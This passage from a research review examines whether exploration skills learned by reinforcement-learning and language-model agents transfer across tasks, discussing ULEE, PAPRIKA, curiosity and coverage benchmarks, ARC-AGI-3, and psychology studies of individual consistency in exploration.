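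In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, agents trained with their method learned faster than agents trained from scratch at moving a point to a goal, running at a given speed and walking a four-legged robot to a goal. The method also did better than a policy first trained on a novelty bonus. On the first two tasks, it eventually matched an agent trained on hand-designed versions of the test tasks. Rewards from a discriminator with random weights also helped on the point and four-legged robot tasks, though less than DIAYN's rewards on harder tasks. Varied rewards of almost any kind therefore seem to teach an agent something useful about its environment. But the environment was the same in training and testing, and the researchers attribute the faster learning to quick adaptation as well as exploration.

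### How ULEE chooses its goals

Pappalardo's method, ULEE (Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration), trains a policy on self-set goals without giving it those goals. The policy is a small Transformer trained much like RL², over "lifetimes" of many episodes in one environment with one goal. During training, that goal determines the reward, and the agent has to infer the goal.

A second policy looks for suitable goals. In each new environment, it runs for two episodes of 256 steps, and every fifteenth state it visits becomes a candidate. Its own reward is the difficulty of the states it reaches, so it learns to get to places and arrangements that the main policy would struggle to reproduce. ULEE measures difficulty at the end of a lifetime:

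$$d(g)=1-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=H-K+1}^{H}\Pr(\text{the agent reaches } g \text{ in episode } j)$$

where H is the number of episodes in the lifetime and K is 5. If the agent reaches the goal in two of its last five episodes, the estimated difficulty is 0.6. What happened earlier doesn't count, so the agent isn't marked down for failing while it explores.

Running a whole lifetime for every candidate would take too long, so a third network learns to predict difficulty from goals the agent has recently practised. ULEE then picks at random among candidates with a predicted difficulty between 0.1 and 0.9, or among all of them if none qualifies.

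Measuring difficulty after adaptation changes which goals the agent practises. For example, a key may be hidden so well that the agent almost never finds it in the first episode but finds it by the end in half its lifetimes. A sampler that measured difficulty only on first attempts would reject this goal as too hard. ULEE would keep it, and the goal rewards searching over several episodes.

### Results on held-out tasks

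Pappalardo tested ULEE in XLand-MiniGrid on 13-by-13 grids with four or six rooms, where the agent sees only a five-by-five area. The external goals are of 13 types, such as holding a certain object or placing one object beside another. In the easiest of the three benchmarks, the agent can reach the goal directly. In the other two, it may first have to trigger up to two hidden rules that transform objects, and other rules can lead to dead ends. Each benchmark drew on a million combinations of goal, rules and objects, and Pappalardo kept a tenth of them for testing. The agent trained for 5 billion steps without seeing any external goal or reward.

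Within 20 episodes, ULEE reached more than twice as many held-out goals as either a random policy or DIAYN on all three benchmarks. Over 30 episodes, its average reward rose up to threefold. The reward for success ranges from close to 1 for immediate success to 0.1 for success at the last moment, so this increase could come from more frequent successes, quicker ones or both. Versions of ULEE that searched for candidate goals at random improved a little in the first few episodes and then levelled off. Judging difficulty after adaptation also helped more on the harder benchmarks.

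On two of the three benchmarks, ULEE still earned no reward on 60% of the tasks. One reason may be that its memory covers only about 256 steps, the length of one unsuccessful episode. After a series of failures, it can vary its behaviour, but it can't remember enough earlier attempts to rule things out systematically over 20 episodes. Successful episodes end early, so several fit into memory, and the starting arrangement stays the same throughout a lifetime. Repeating a successful route is therefore much easier than keeping track of a long search.

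The rising reward suggests that the agent uses what it finds, as we would expect of a skill. It doesn't rule out a drive to seek information, because each episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, leaving it no chance to keep exploring. To test for such a drive, an experimenter could let episodes continue after success and see whether the agent keeps opening doors.

### The choice of goal space

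ULEE's designer chose how to describe the training goals but did not write the goals themselves. A function f converts each state into a goal description, and the agent succeeds when it reaches a state with the same description. Pappalardo compared two such functions. Count goals specify how many of each kind of object are on the grid. Layout goals specify the exact contents of every cell and the agent's position.

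After pretraining on the four-room benchmark with hidden rules, both versions attempted classic MiniGrid tasks. The table gives the average reward over the last ten of 30 episodes, with the standard deviation across four training runs.

| Task | Random policy | Count goals | Layout goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door | 0.03 | 0.75 ± 0.16 | 0.02 ± 0.01 |
| Unlock a door and pick up an object | 0.00 | 0.68 ± 0.15 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
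| Unlock a door and walk to a square (8×8) | 0.01 | 0.24 ± 0.24 | 0.02 ± 0.01 |
| Walk to a square in an empty room (8×8) | 0.11 | 0.64 ± 0.22 | 0.70 ± 0.25 |
| Walk to a square in an empty room (16×16) | 0.05 | 0.23 ± 0.15 | 0.53 ± 0.36 |
| The same, from a random start (16×16) | 0.15 | 0.17 ± 0.10 | 0.47 ± 0.31 |

The two agents had the same network, training method and environments, and neither had trained on an external reward, but one learned to unlock doors and the other did no better than chance. The difference therefore came from the goal space, which acted as a hidden family of reward functions.

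Walking across an empty room never changes the number of objects on the grid, so no count goal can reward the agent for being in one part of the room rather than another. Count goals do reward picking up a key, because that removes it from the grid. Training on them therefore gives the agent good reason to handle objects but little reason to inspect empty floor. This fits the third row of the table, where the count agent does much worse when it has to finish by walking to a square than when it only has to open the door, although results on the task that ends at the square varied widely between runs.

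Layout goals can describe an open door, so the second agent's reward family included unlocking, but it was probably too rare. An agent can reach many layouts by walking, and far fewer by finding a key and using it on the right door. The lamp example showed the same effect in theory, where a goal that made up less than an eighth of training was not worth preparing for. To predict what an agent will look for, we need to know which kinds of goals were possible in training and how often each kind occurred.

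The evidence is stronger for unlocking doors than for empty rooms, where the results of the two versions overlap. However, DIAYN showed a similar pattern in the empty rooms, averaging 0.72 with layouts and 0.18 with counts in the 8-by-8 room. Count goals did not help DIAYN unlock doors (it scored 0.01), so a suitable goal space isn't enough without a good way to train on it.

The table doesn't show whether the layout agent failed to find the key or found it and failed to use it. Recording how often it picked up keys would help to tell which. When Pappalardo used both agents as starting points for ordinary meta-RL with external rewards, the count agent was ahead at first, but after 5 billion steps there was almost no difference, at least on the main benchmark.

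A designer probably can't avoid making such a choice. In *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) argue that goals shouldn't depend on things the agent can't control. An agent whose goals are exact images might try to change the colour of the sky, or decide that it hasn't reached the garden because the weather is different. They prefer goals expressed in words, which can leave out irrelevant details and be combined into new goals. But leaving something out means deciding that it will never matter. For example, a cook whose goals never mentioned cables would have no practice in checking cables.

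### Other recent tests with external goals

Pappalardo's tests of quick adaptation compared ULEE with DIAYN and random behaviour, but not with a policy pretrained on novelty. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) compared 24 intrinsic objectives based on curiosity, varied behaviour or competence. They used each agent's experience to train a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions, and measured how well it supported control on later tasks. Rewarding novelty both within an episode and over the agent's lifetime worked best on visual tasks made from recombined elements, so self-set goals are not clearly the best preparation for external ones. However, these experiments tested whether the data were useful for later goals, and a good world model doesn't show that an agent would explore well in a new environment.

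*BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer et al., 2025) tests whether an agent that knows its goal can find out by experiment how to reach it. A simulated robot receives target positions for a set of blocks and may practise for many episodes. In one task, two blocks have to rest side by side on a single block. If all three are aligned squarely, each upper block's centre of mass is directly above an edge of the lower block, so the structure is unstable. Turning the lower block by about 45 degrees makes the structure stable, because the block's diagonal, which is longer than its sides, then lies under the two upper blocks.

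Ghugare and colleagues trained seven algorithms from scratch on *BuilderBench* tasks with up to four blocks, and none succeeded once the tasks became complex enough. Agents built on language models from early 2026 did well on the easy tasks, but the best solved only two of the 27 hard ones. On the task with three blocks, one agent repeated the obvious placement and then concluded that the structure was impossible. A goal-conditioned policy could receive these targets in a format it already accepts, so *BuilderBench* would be a good test of whether setting its own goals had taught an agent to experiment.

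Language models can also set the goals. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that plays 3D video games by following instructions. Google's Gemini model proposes tasks that seem achievable from the current state and scores the agent's attempts. The agent improves by training on these scored attempts, even in game worlds that were not part of its original training. It still receives every task in words, so it doesn't have to discover what the task is.

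The tasks a language model suggests also come from a family of reward functions, although nobody has specified it. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes a language-model agent that invents its own tasks and solves them very well. The tasks varied considerably with the prompt's wording and tended to be common in the model's training data. User feedback could steer the agent towards more novel ones. The evaluation was qualitative, so it doesn't show whether practising these tasks would help the agent with goals that are rare in its training data.

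## Language-model agents trained to gather information, tested on new kinds of task

A language model can act as an agent if a program gives it a description of its task and the results of its actions so far. The model then writes its next action as text, such as a question, a move in a game or a computer command. The description usually states the goal, so the model can read even a goal it has never pursued. Before it is trained to act, the model is also pretrained on a huge amount of human writing, which includes plenty of advice on how to investigate things. Wide transfer is therefore more plausible than in a network like RL², which starts without pretraining, but it is harder to tell which part of the training produced it.

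### Ten games about finding things out

In *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025), Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues used a method they call PAPRIKA to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, on ten groups of text games.

| Group | What the agent does | What counts as success | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty questions | Asks yes-or-no questions | Naming the secret topic | 20 |
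| Guess my city | Asks open questions | Naming the city | 20 |
| Murder mystery | Questions people, examines evidence | Naming the culprit | 20 |
| Customer service | Asks about a fault, suggests checks | Suggesting the right repair | 20 |
| Wordle | Guesses five-letter words | Guessing the secret word | 6 |
| Mastermind | Guesses four-digit codes | Guessing the secret code | 12 |
| Cellular automata | Proposes rules that change a row of cells | Finding a rule that gives the right outputs | 6 |
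| Battleship | Fires at cells of a grid | Sinking three hidden ships | 20 |
| Minesweeper | Uncovers cells of a grid | Uncovering every cell without a mine | 20 |
| Bandit | Presses buttons that sometimes pay out | Naming the button that pays out most often | 21 |

The model learned from its own attempts. It played each training task 20 times (100 times for Mastermind, which it rarely won), with extra randomness so that the attempts differed. It then trained to imitate the successful ones. In a further stage, Tajwar and colleagues paired the attempt that succeeded in the fewest turns with a randomly chosen worse one, which had either failed or taken many more turns. For each pair, training increases

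$$\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(h_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(h_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(h_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(h_l)}\right)$$

where h_w is the better attempt and h_l the worse one. π(h) is the probability that the model writes its side of attempt h, and π_ref(h) is the same probability under the original model. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The formula rewards the model for making the better attempt more likely relative to the worse one. A second term keeps the better attempt from becoming less likely overall. As in RL², nothing here pays for information directly. A good question helps only because it leads to success in fewer turns.

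Training on all ten groups raised the model's average success rate by 47% relative to its starting rate. To test transfer, Tajwar and colleagues left one group out, trained on the other nine and tested on the missing one. Success rose from 42.25% to 62.25% on the bandit, but the improvement on Mastermind was minimal. They don't expect the method to generalise to every new group, and say that some groups might show no transfer or even negative transfer. Training the same model on 100,000 ordinary chats made it worse at the games, so more practice with long conversations doesn't explain the gains.

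The bandit result is less impressive when compared with a simple rule. The best button pays out with a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, and each of the others with a probability of at most 0.4. With five buttons and 20 presses, an agent that pressed each button four times and named the one that paid out most often would be right about 76% of the time. Part of the gain may also come from learning the answer format rather than from better exploration. In the games that a program scores, an attempt fails if its answer is in the wrong format. The bandit uses the same format as several training games, so practice on those could raise the agent's bandit score even if it chose buttons no more wisely. Counting only correctly formatted attempts would show how much of the gain remains.

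An agent can get enough information to win Mastermind in 12 guesses. Identifying one of the 10,000 possible codes takes about 13.3 bits. Each reply gives the number of digits in the right place and the number in the wrong place, and since there are 14 possible replies, each provides at most 3.8 bits. When the model loses, it may have chosen uninformative guesses, or it may have chosen reasonable ones and failed to work out which codes the replies ruled out. A program that lists the codes still possible after each guess could distinguish the two.

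### How unrelated are the rewards?

The ten games involve very different subjects and kinds of feedback. Information about a city is useless for choosing a button, so by the overlap measure proposed earlier, the games have almost nothing in common. Their reward functions, however, are much alike. In eight of the games, the agent succeeds by stating a hidden answer, and in the other two it has to uncover hidden positions on a grid. Training favours doing this quickly in every game except the bandit, where the number of presses is fixed. An agent that does well on a new game may therefore have learned a useful general strategy for finding hidden information, such as ruling out as many possibilities as it can with each action, but the new game still rewards it for much the same thing as the games it trained on.

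None of the games makes information useless or harmful, so testing on a held-out game can't show whether the agent learned a skill for gathering useful information or a general drive to seek it. The training aims at the skill. Tajwar and colleagues write that they want the agent to gather only what a task requires, whereas intrinsic motivation may reward it for learning anything at all. Preferring the shortest successful attempt serves that aim, since unneeded questions use up turns. "Curious" in their title therefore means something narrower than a general drive. The trained agent still wastes some questions. In one game of twenty questions, it asked whether the animal was a shark after learning that it was a mammal.

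Another test comes closer to changing the reward while keeping the environment. It used a bandit scored on the payouts collected along the way, not on naming the best button at the end. Pressing poor buttons now meant a lower score, so the agent had to decide when to stop exploring. PAPRIKA did better than the original model when there were few buttons, but its advantage faded as the number of buttons grew.

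### Useful things that nobody mentioned

An agent playing a guessing game knows there is something to find out, but in ordinary work it may come across useful information it wasn't looking for. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) define environmental curiosity as the ability to recognise and investigate unexpected but relevant observations. To measure it, they put a complete solution to each task where the agent would probably see it.

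Engländer and colleagues used three existing benchmarks. Terminal-Bench consists of varied command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified consists of bugs to fix in real software projects. In both, they added a file called "solution.sh" to the agent's working folder. AppWorld consists of everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as sending messages. There they added a command documented as returning the complete solution.

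An attempt counts as a discovery if the solution appears in the output the agent receives, and as an interaction if the agent then refers to it in a command, for instance by opening the file. If c of the n attempts at a task include an interaction, the chance of at least one interaction in k attempts is

$$\text{interaction@}k=\mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

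where n was 10. If an agent interacts with the solution in three of ten attempts, interaction@1 is 0.3 and interaction@2 is about 0.53. The formula for discovery has the same form. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b saw the documentation of the solution command in 97.54% of its attempts at AppWorld and called the command in 0.53% of them.

To study transfer, Engländer and colleagues trained three versions of the language model Command A Reasoning. One trained on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench (14,005 turns), one on AppWorld's training tasks (15,841 turns) and one on SWE-smith, a set of software repair tasks (21,424 turns). Each set was repeated to give about 30,000 turns of training. These examples came from gpt-oss-120b, which attempted each task five times, and the researchers kept only the shortest successful attempt. All three versions also trained on the same general examples of tool use.

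The table shows the rates for single attempts. The last column is interactions divided by discoveries, which is the share of discoveries that the agent followed up.

| Benchmark | Practised on | Discovered | Interacted | Followed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Terminal jobs | 79.7% | 50.3% | 63% |
| Terminal-Bench | Software repairs | 72.9% | 47.5% | 65% |
| Terminal-Bench | AppWorld | 65.6% | 40.8% | 62% |
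| SWE-Bench Verified | Software repairs | 93.0% | 21.5% | 23% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Terminal jobs | 93.9% | 14.8% | 16% |
| AppWorld | AppWorld | 98.4% | 3.7% | 4% |
| AppWorld | Terminal jobs | 90.8% | 6.3% | 7% |

Engländer and colleagues conclude that curiosity does not transfer across domains, because the agent trained on terminal jobs interacted with the solution more often on Terminal-Bench (50.3% against 47.5%) and the agent trained on software repairs interacted with it more often on SWE-Bench Verified (21.48% against 14.76%). On Terminal-Bench, however, the gap arises entirely because the agent trained on terminal jobs found the solution more often. Once they had seen it, all three agents investigated it about equally often, and the agent trained on software repairs did so slightly more than the one trained on terminal jobs. On SWE-Bench Verified, the agents did differ in how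 often they investigated a solution they had seen, but the result comes from one training run of each agent.

These comparisons show only that practice in the same domain sometimes helps more than practice elsewhere. To test whether anything transfers, we would need the interaction rate of an agent with neither kind of practice. The closest available comparison is a model trained only on the general examples of tool use. It solved 5.12% of ordinary Terminal-Bench tasks, while the agent trained on software repairs solved 27.13%. Engländer and colleagues take the general model's near-failure as evidence that task-specific practice produced the other agents' curiosity. If they are right, the 47.5% that the software agent achieved on unfamiliar terminal jobs is a case of transfer.

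On AppWorld, the agent trained on AppWorld was less likely to use the solution than the one trained on terminal jobs, although it was better at the tasks, succeeding in 44.2% of single attempts against 34.5%. Engländer and colleagues regard AppWorld as a narrow part of what Terminal-Bench covers, and suggest that narrow practice reduces the variety of approaches an agent tries. They also think the training examples are partly responsible, because the results of an expert's commands nearly always fit the expert's plan. An agent that imitates such examples learns to look for particular information and ignore the rest. Keeping only the shortest successes probably adds to this, because it removes examples that a detour made longer.

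Engländer and colleagues also tried three kinds of training to make agents respond to unexpected information. One removed files partway through a task and then put them back. None of the three increased the interaction rate.

### Rewarding coverage

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how task training affects an agent's exploration when it has no task. They used three text environments: ALFWorld, where the agent moves household objects; ScienceWorld, where it carries out simple experiments; and TextCraft, where it combines materials into objects. For each environment, they used the simulator's records to list checkpoints, which were places, objects and possible actions. They told the agent to explore thoroughly and gave it up to 100 steps. Its coverage was the share of checkpoints it reached.

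To test whether the exploration was useful, the researchers gave each agent's notes to the same untrained model, Qwen3-4B, and had it attempt tasks in the environment. This separates gathering information from using it, although a four-billion-parameter model is not a very competent planner. The table gives averages over the three environments, and the last column shows the change in Qwen3-4B's success rate when it received the notes.

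| Agent that explored | Coverage | Effect of its notes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 points |
| The same, after task training | 12.6% | −1.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 points |
| The same, after task training | 18.8% | −0.8 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 points |

Task training, which was reinforcement learning that rewarded only task completion, reduced coverage in both smaller models, even though they had trained in these same three environments. Much of the decline came from the models stopping early. In ScienceWorld, Qwen2.5-7B explored for 63.4 steps on average before task training and 7.4 afterwards. In one bedroom, a task-trained agent read the list of furniture and immediately wrote "done". Its notes on the room contained only general knowledge about households.

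The agent had explicit instructions to explore, so it failed at its goal by stopping at once, though stopping would be reasonable for an agent that gathers information only when a goal requires it. The result counts against the idea that task rewards alone create a lasting drive to seek information, at least in small models trained on tasks like these. It is weaker evidence about skill, because coverage includes many facts that no task would need. After task training, the notes from Qwen3-4B covered less but also did less harm.

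Ye and colleagues then used coverage as a reward. The agent explored the same environment eight times, and training made the runs with above-average coverage more likely. In their main method, they mixed these runs with ordinary task runs in a ratio of one to five. The results for Qwen3-4B, again averaged over the three environments, were:

| Training | Success without exploring first | Success after exploring first |
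|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Task rewards only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Coverage reward only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Both | 77.2% | 79.5% |

The third row shows transfer from exploration to tasks. This agent had never been rewarded for completing a task, yet its success rate more than doubled. It may have learned both how to explore and a good deal about the environments' commands, such as having to stand beside a fridge before using it to cool something. Only the agents trained on coverage consistently benefited from exploring first.

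Exploration training also changed how agents behaved when their attempts failed. Agents trained only on task rewards repeated earlier actions 63.4% of the time, compared with 24.9% for agents trained on both task and exploration rewards. They also rarely took a step just to gather information (1.0% compared with 7.5%).

The only unfamiliar environments in the study were altered versions of ALFWorld. Ye and colleagues moved objects, changed what an agent must do before using something, or added similar objects as distractions. Agents trained only on tasks did much worse in these versions. Those trained on both rewards and allowed to explore first had the highest success rate and the smallest decline. This shows that learned exploration can cope with changes to a household environment, but the goals stayed the same, so the study did not test whether it transfers to a new kind of reward.

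### Why training helped in one study and hurt in another

PAPRIKA's agent explored better in a game it hadn't practised, while Ye and colleagues' task training made agents explore less in places they had practised in. Neither training method rewarded exploration itself. The results probably differ because an agent can't reliably win PAPRIKA's games without gathering information, but can often succeed in ALFWorld with a familiar routine, such as checking the usual places for a mug. Training on total reward should therefore teach exploration in PAPRIKA's games and discourage it in ALFWorld, as the theory of Bayes-optimal exploration predicts.

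PAPRIKA trained the model only on its own attempts. Before this training, the best of 20 attempts already succeeded on all of the bandit training tasks and 84% of the twenty-questions topics. The model had the necessary strategies from pretraining but used them unreliably, and training on nine games may have made it choose them more often in the tenth. This is a real benefit, but it is different from learning to explore in nine games and then inventing a way to explore in another. Even if Battleship is left out of the training set, it isn't new to a model that has already read about it.

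An agent's behaviour also depends on whether its instructions ask it to explore. PAPRIKA's instructions for the bandit tell the agent to choose buttons that will give it information, and its murder-mystery instructions tell it to be "information seeking". Engländer and colleagues did not tell their agents to expect a solution, but their instructions asked for different amounts of exploration. The agent trained on terminal jobs followed up 63% of its discoveries on Terminal-Bench, where it was told to investigate every file it found; 16% on SWE-Bench Verified, where it was asked to read relevant code; and 7% on AppWorld, where it was asked only to list the available commands. The benchmarks differ in other ways, so the instructions may not fully explain these results. Within Terminal-Bench, though, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the solution in 23.1% of attempts under a basic prompt and in 37.1%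 when told to explore and investigate every file. Asking it to reflect at the moment it discovered the solution raised this to 53.3%.

Finally, PAPRIKA mainly measured success, while Engländer and colleagues measured responses to a surprise and Ye and colleagues measured coverage. An agent that asked only the questions it needed would do well on success and badly on coverage. We would need all three measurements on the same agent, before and after the same training, to know whether the results conflict.

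Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that current language-model agents explore stochastically, meaning they vary their actions without choosing them for what they would reveal. The model's weights stay fixed while it acts, so new observations change its input but not the model. By their stricter definition, a curious agent would predict how its environment will respond and improve those predictions as it acts. It would choose actions that it expects to improve them, and keep what it has learned after the original observations have left its working memory.

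Fixed weights do not establish this, however. RL²'s weights are also fixed during a new task, and Mikulik and colleagues found that networks of this kind can behave almost exactly like Bayes-optimal agents, which choose informative actions whenever doing so raises later reward. Amayuelas and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They accept that a model may improve its predictions within a conversation, but deny that this improvement guides its choice of actions. They say that when the relevant computation happens inside a network, the right conclusion is that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, not that it is absent.

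Their proposed tests would be useful even to someone who rejects the definition. In one, the agent chooses between actions that are about equally good for the task but differ in how much they reveal. Another compares an agent that has received a set of observations with one that hasn't, to separate what the agent learned in the environment from what it already knew from pretraining. The first test could be run before and after training like PAPRIKA's, using information irrelevant to the task. This would show whether the training had produced a preference for information as well as skill at gathering it.

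### Exploring before the goal is known

A fairer test of transfer would keep the agent from knowing its goal while it explores. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure, WorldTest, that largely meets this condition. The agent first interacts with an environment without rewards for as long as it likes, and may reset it at any time. It then faces a challenge with a definite goal in an altered version of the environment.

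Their benchmark, AutumnBench, applies this procedure to 43 small grid worlds, each with three challenges. The agent may have to fill in a hidden part of a scene, notice when the environment's rules have changed, or plan a route to a target arrangement. Five frontier models of the time did substantially worse than the 517 people tested, which Warrier and colleagues attribute to differences in how the models and people explored and updated their beliefs.

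Before the agent explores, the experimenters tell it which of the three kinds of challenge to expect, but not the particular question or target. An agent that expects a planning challenge can therefore concentrate on learning what its actions do. Withholding this information from half the agents would show how much their exploration depends on it. Because exploring carries no penalty, the benchmark can't show whether an agent stops when it has learned enough.

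In the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the agent receives no instructions and has to work out what its actions do and what counts as winning. It sees a grid of coloured cells and has a few possible actions. Each environment has at least six levels, beginning with an easy one, and later levels combine what the agent should have learned in earlier ones. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people, so searching blindly lowers the score.

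People could solve every ARC-AGI-3 environment, while frontier AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. Much newer models have appeared since, so that score doesn't show what agents can do now. Results on an earlier preview show why a simple search is a necessary baseline. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that kept a map of the states it had visited and explored them systematically. Without any training, it solved a median of 30 of the preview's 52 levels, far more than agents based on frontier language models. An agent that had learned to explore well should at least have matched it.

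The ARC Prize Foundation tried to make its environments different from one another and from existing games. Its designers considered two environments too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This could be a useful way to measure how related two tasks are, but the threshold is lenient. If the separate programs are each as short as possible, a program that solves both environments must be at least as long as the longer of the two, so it can save at most half of their combined length. The test would then exclude only pairs whose shortest solution is the same program, and two environments could share most of their solution and still count as distinct.

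It is also hard to ensure that a test is new to a language model. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 on an earlier ARC benchmark, the model correctly used the benchmark's code for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. The foundation now recommends that private test environments differ substantially from any public examples. Even then, a high score would reflect everything in a model's training. To measure what practice at gathering information contributes, researchers could run one model on these environments before and after training like PAPRIKA's, and compare how many actions it takes to discover each goal.

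## Whether people and animals explore consistently across tasks

Psychologists test whether people explore consistently by giving the same people several tasks that call for exploration and checking whether those who explore more than others in one task also do so in the next. For example, someone who opens every cupboard in an unfamiliar kitchen may also read the whole menu in a restaurant, or may order the same dish every time. Psychologists can't control what participants learned before the study.

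Exploring consistently could mean three things. Individuals may differ in a stable way, so that the same people explore most in every task. Searching in one task may change how a person searches in the next. Or all members of a species may share a drive to seek information. Low correlations between tasks are evidence against stable individual differences but not against a shared drive, because a correlation depends only on how far each person is from the average. If everyone took five extra looks in every task, the averages would rise by five but the correlations would not change.

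### How noise hides a general tendency

To look for stable differences, researchers first estimate each task's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people rather than from chance, mood or the strategy a person tried that day. They do this by having people repeat the task and correlating the two sets of scores. They then check whether scores on different tasks correlate, or whether a single unobserved quantity, called a factor, can account for the correlations among many tasks.

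Noise makes the correlation between two tasks look smaller than it is:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2}$$

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two tasks. If the true correlation is 0.5 and each task has a reliability of 0.4, the observed correlation is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. A study needs about 194 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 at the usual 5% level, compared with 29 people for a correlation of 0.5.

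Researchers can also use the formula in reverse to estimate the true correlation, but the estimate depends on which reliability they use. Scores from two halves of one session usually correlate more strongly than scores from two sessions a month apart, because a person's mood and strategy tend to last through the session. Reliability measured over the longer interval is more appropriate for claims about lasting tendencies.

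### Similar tasks, different explorers

Von Helversen, Mata and colleagues (2018), in *Foraging, exploration, or search?*, gave 261 people three tasks and found that no single factor accounted for exploration in all three. Exploring more meant visiting more ponds in a fishing task, switching more often between options in a bandit task, and considering more applicants before accepting one in a task about choosing a candidate.

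Measurement noise can't explain much of the inconsistency between tasks. Each person did a short and a long version of every task, and *Self-guided transitions and creative idea search* (Koutstaal, 2025) gives the correlations between versions as 0.82 for fishing, 0.95 for the bandit and 0.62 for choosing applicants. At these reliabilities, a true correlation of 0.5 between fishing and the bandit would appear as 0.44, but people who switched more in the bandit seemed to explore slightly less in the other two tasks. Koutstaal suggests that differences between the tasks may have hidden a common tendency. For example, the bandit offers the same options throughout, while the applicants keep changing.

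Anvari, Billinger and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the convergent validity, domain generality, and temporal stability of selected measures*, therefore chose five tasks with more in common and gave them to 678 people, along with four questionnaire measures. One was a bandit task, and in another, the "alien game", people searched through combinations of attributes. A third measured how many boxes people opened before stopping. The last two were especially alike. In the sampling task, people could try options as often as they wanted before making a choice that counted, and in the observe-or-bet task, they could either watch an outcome without earning points or bet on it.

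The only significant correlations between different tasks were 0.17 and 0.23, both between the bandit and the alien game. For most other pairs, including the sampling and observe-or-bet tasks, the correlation was significantly below 0.2, the lowest value that Anvari and colleagues would accept as agreement. They found no satisfactory model that included a general tendency to explore. Yet people were fairly consistent within each task. When 254 of them came back a month later, their new scores correlated with their earlier ones at 0.54 on average (range 0.44 to 0.69).

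Anvari and colleagues doubt that low reliability explains the result, because task scores were as consistent within a session as questionnaire scores. But if both tasks have a reliability of 0.54 over a month, an observed correlation of 0.2 corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.37. Their results therefore rule out a strong general tendency in most pairs of these tasks, but a modest one remains possible.

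The same study shows that small samples can mislead. In a pilot with 38 people, Anvari and colleagues found a correlation of 0.44 between the sampling and observe-or-bet tasks. An earlier study by other researchers had found a correlation of −0.33 with 56 people. Both results were statistically significant, but the correlation among 678 people was too weak to support either.

### What bandit tasks have in common

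Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, reached a more favourable conclusion using only bandit tasks. They tested 236 people on three bandit tasks and used data from 175 of them for a second session six weeks later. In the restless bandit, the average payouts of all four options drifted over 200 choices. In the two-armed bandit, one, both or neither of the payouts drifted. In the Horizon task, payouts were stable, and people made four choices fixed by the experimenters, then either one or six free choices. Exploring on the first free choice makes more sense when there are six than when there is only one.

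How often people switched between options was fairly consistent across the bandits, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.49. But a person may switch to learn about an option, to follow a changing payout or out of boredom. To separate such causes, Witte and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to each person's choices. They used it to estimate directed exploration, which is a preference for options the person knows little about, and what they call value-guided exploration, which depends on how strongly the difference in expected reward affects the choice.

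The table shows how reliability affects the results. The last column applies the formula above, using reliabilities over one month for the alien game and bandit and over six weeks for the rest.

| Measures compared | Observed correlation | Reliabilities | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien game and bandit (stronger of two results) | 0.23 | 0.64 and about 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Directed exploration, restless and two-armed bandits | 0.39 | 0.51 and 0.51 | 0.76 |
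| Directed exploration, Horizon task and each of the other bandits | 0.12 and 0.17 | 0.30 and 0.51 | 0.31 and 0.43 |
| Value-guided exploration, restless and two-armed bandits | −0.17 | 0.47 and 0.47 | −0.36 |

The restless and two-armed bandits may therefore measure much the same preference for unfamiliar options. But the corrected figure of 0.76 could be too high, because people did both tasks in one session and a passing mood could have affected both. Scores on the Horizon task match the others less closely, even after correction. The task originally measured exploration as the difference between the long and short conditions, and subtracting one noisy score from another produces a noisier one.

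A correction for noise can't turn a negative correlation into a positive one. The negative correlation here probably came from the model of the two-armed bandit, which also included a form of random exploration. The two estimates tended to trade off against each other. After Witte and colleagues removed that part of the model and stopped subtracting the short condition in the Horizon task, they could extract a factor for value-guided exploration to which all three bandits contributed. People's scores on this factor correlated at 0.78 between the two sessions.

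This is good evidence that people differ in a stable way, but the difference is probably not in how much they want information. Despite the name, a high score for value-guided exploration means choosing the apparently better option more consistently, and simulated players with higher scores earned more. The factor also correlated at 0.37 with working memory, the ability to hold and update information in mind. *Individual differences in exploring versus exploiting and links to delay discounting* likewise cites earlier evidence that people with greater working memory capacity explore more. Some of the apparent consistency in exploration across tasks may therefore come from people's ability to keep track of payouts.

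The factor for directed exploration, which is closer to information seeking, had weaker support. It came mostly from the restless bandit and hardly at all from the Horizon task. The model containing both factors worked only on data from the second session. Neither factor correlated significantly with questionnaires about exploration and openness.

### A common style of exploring

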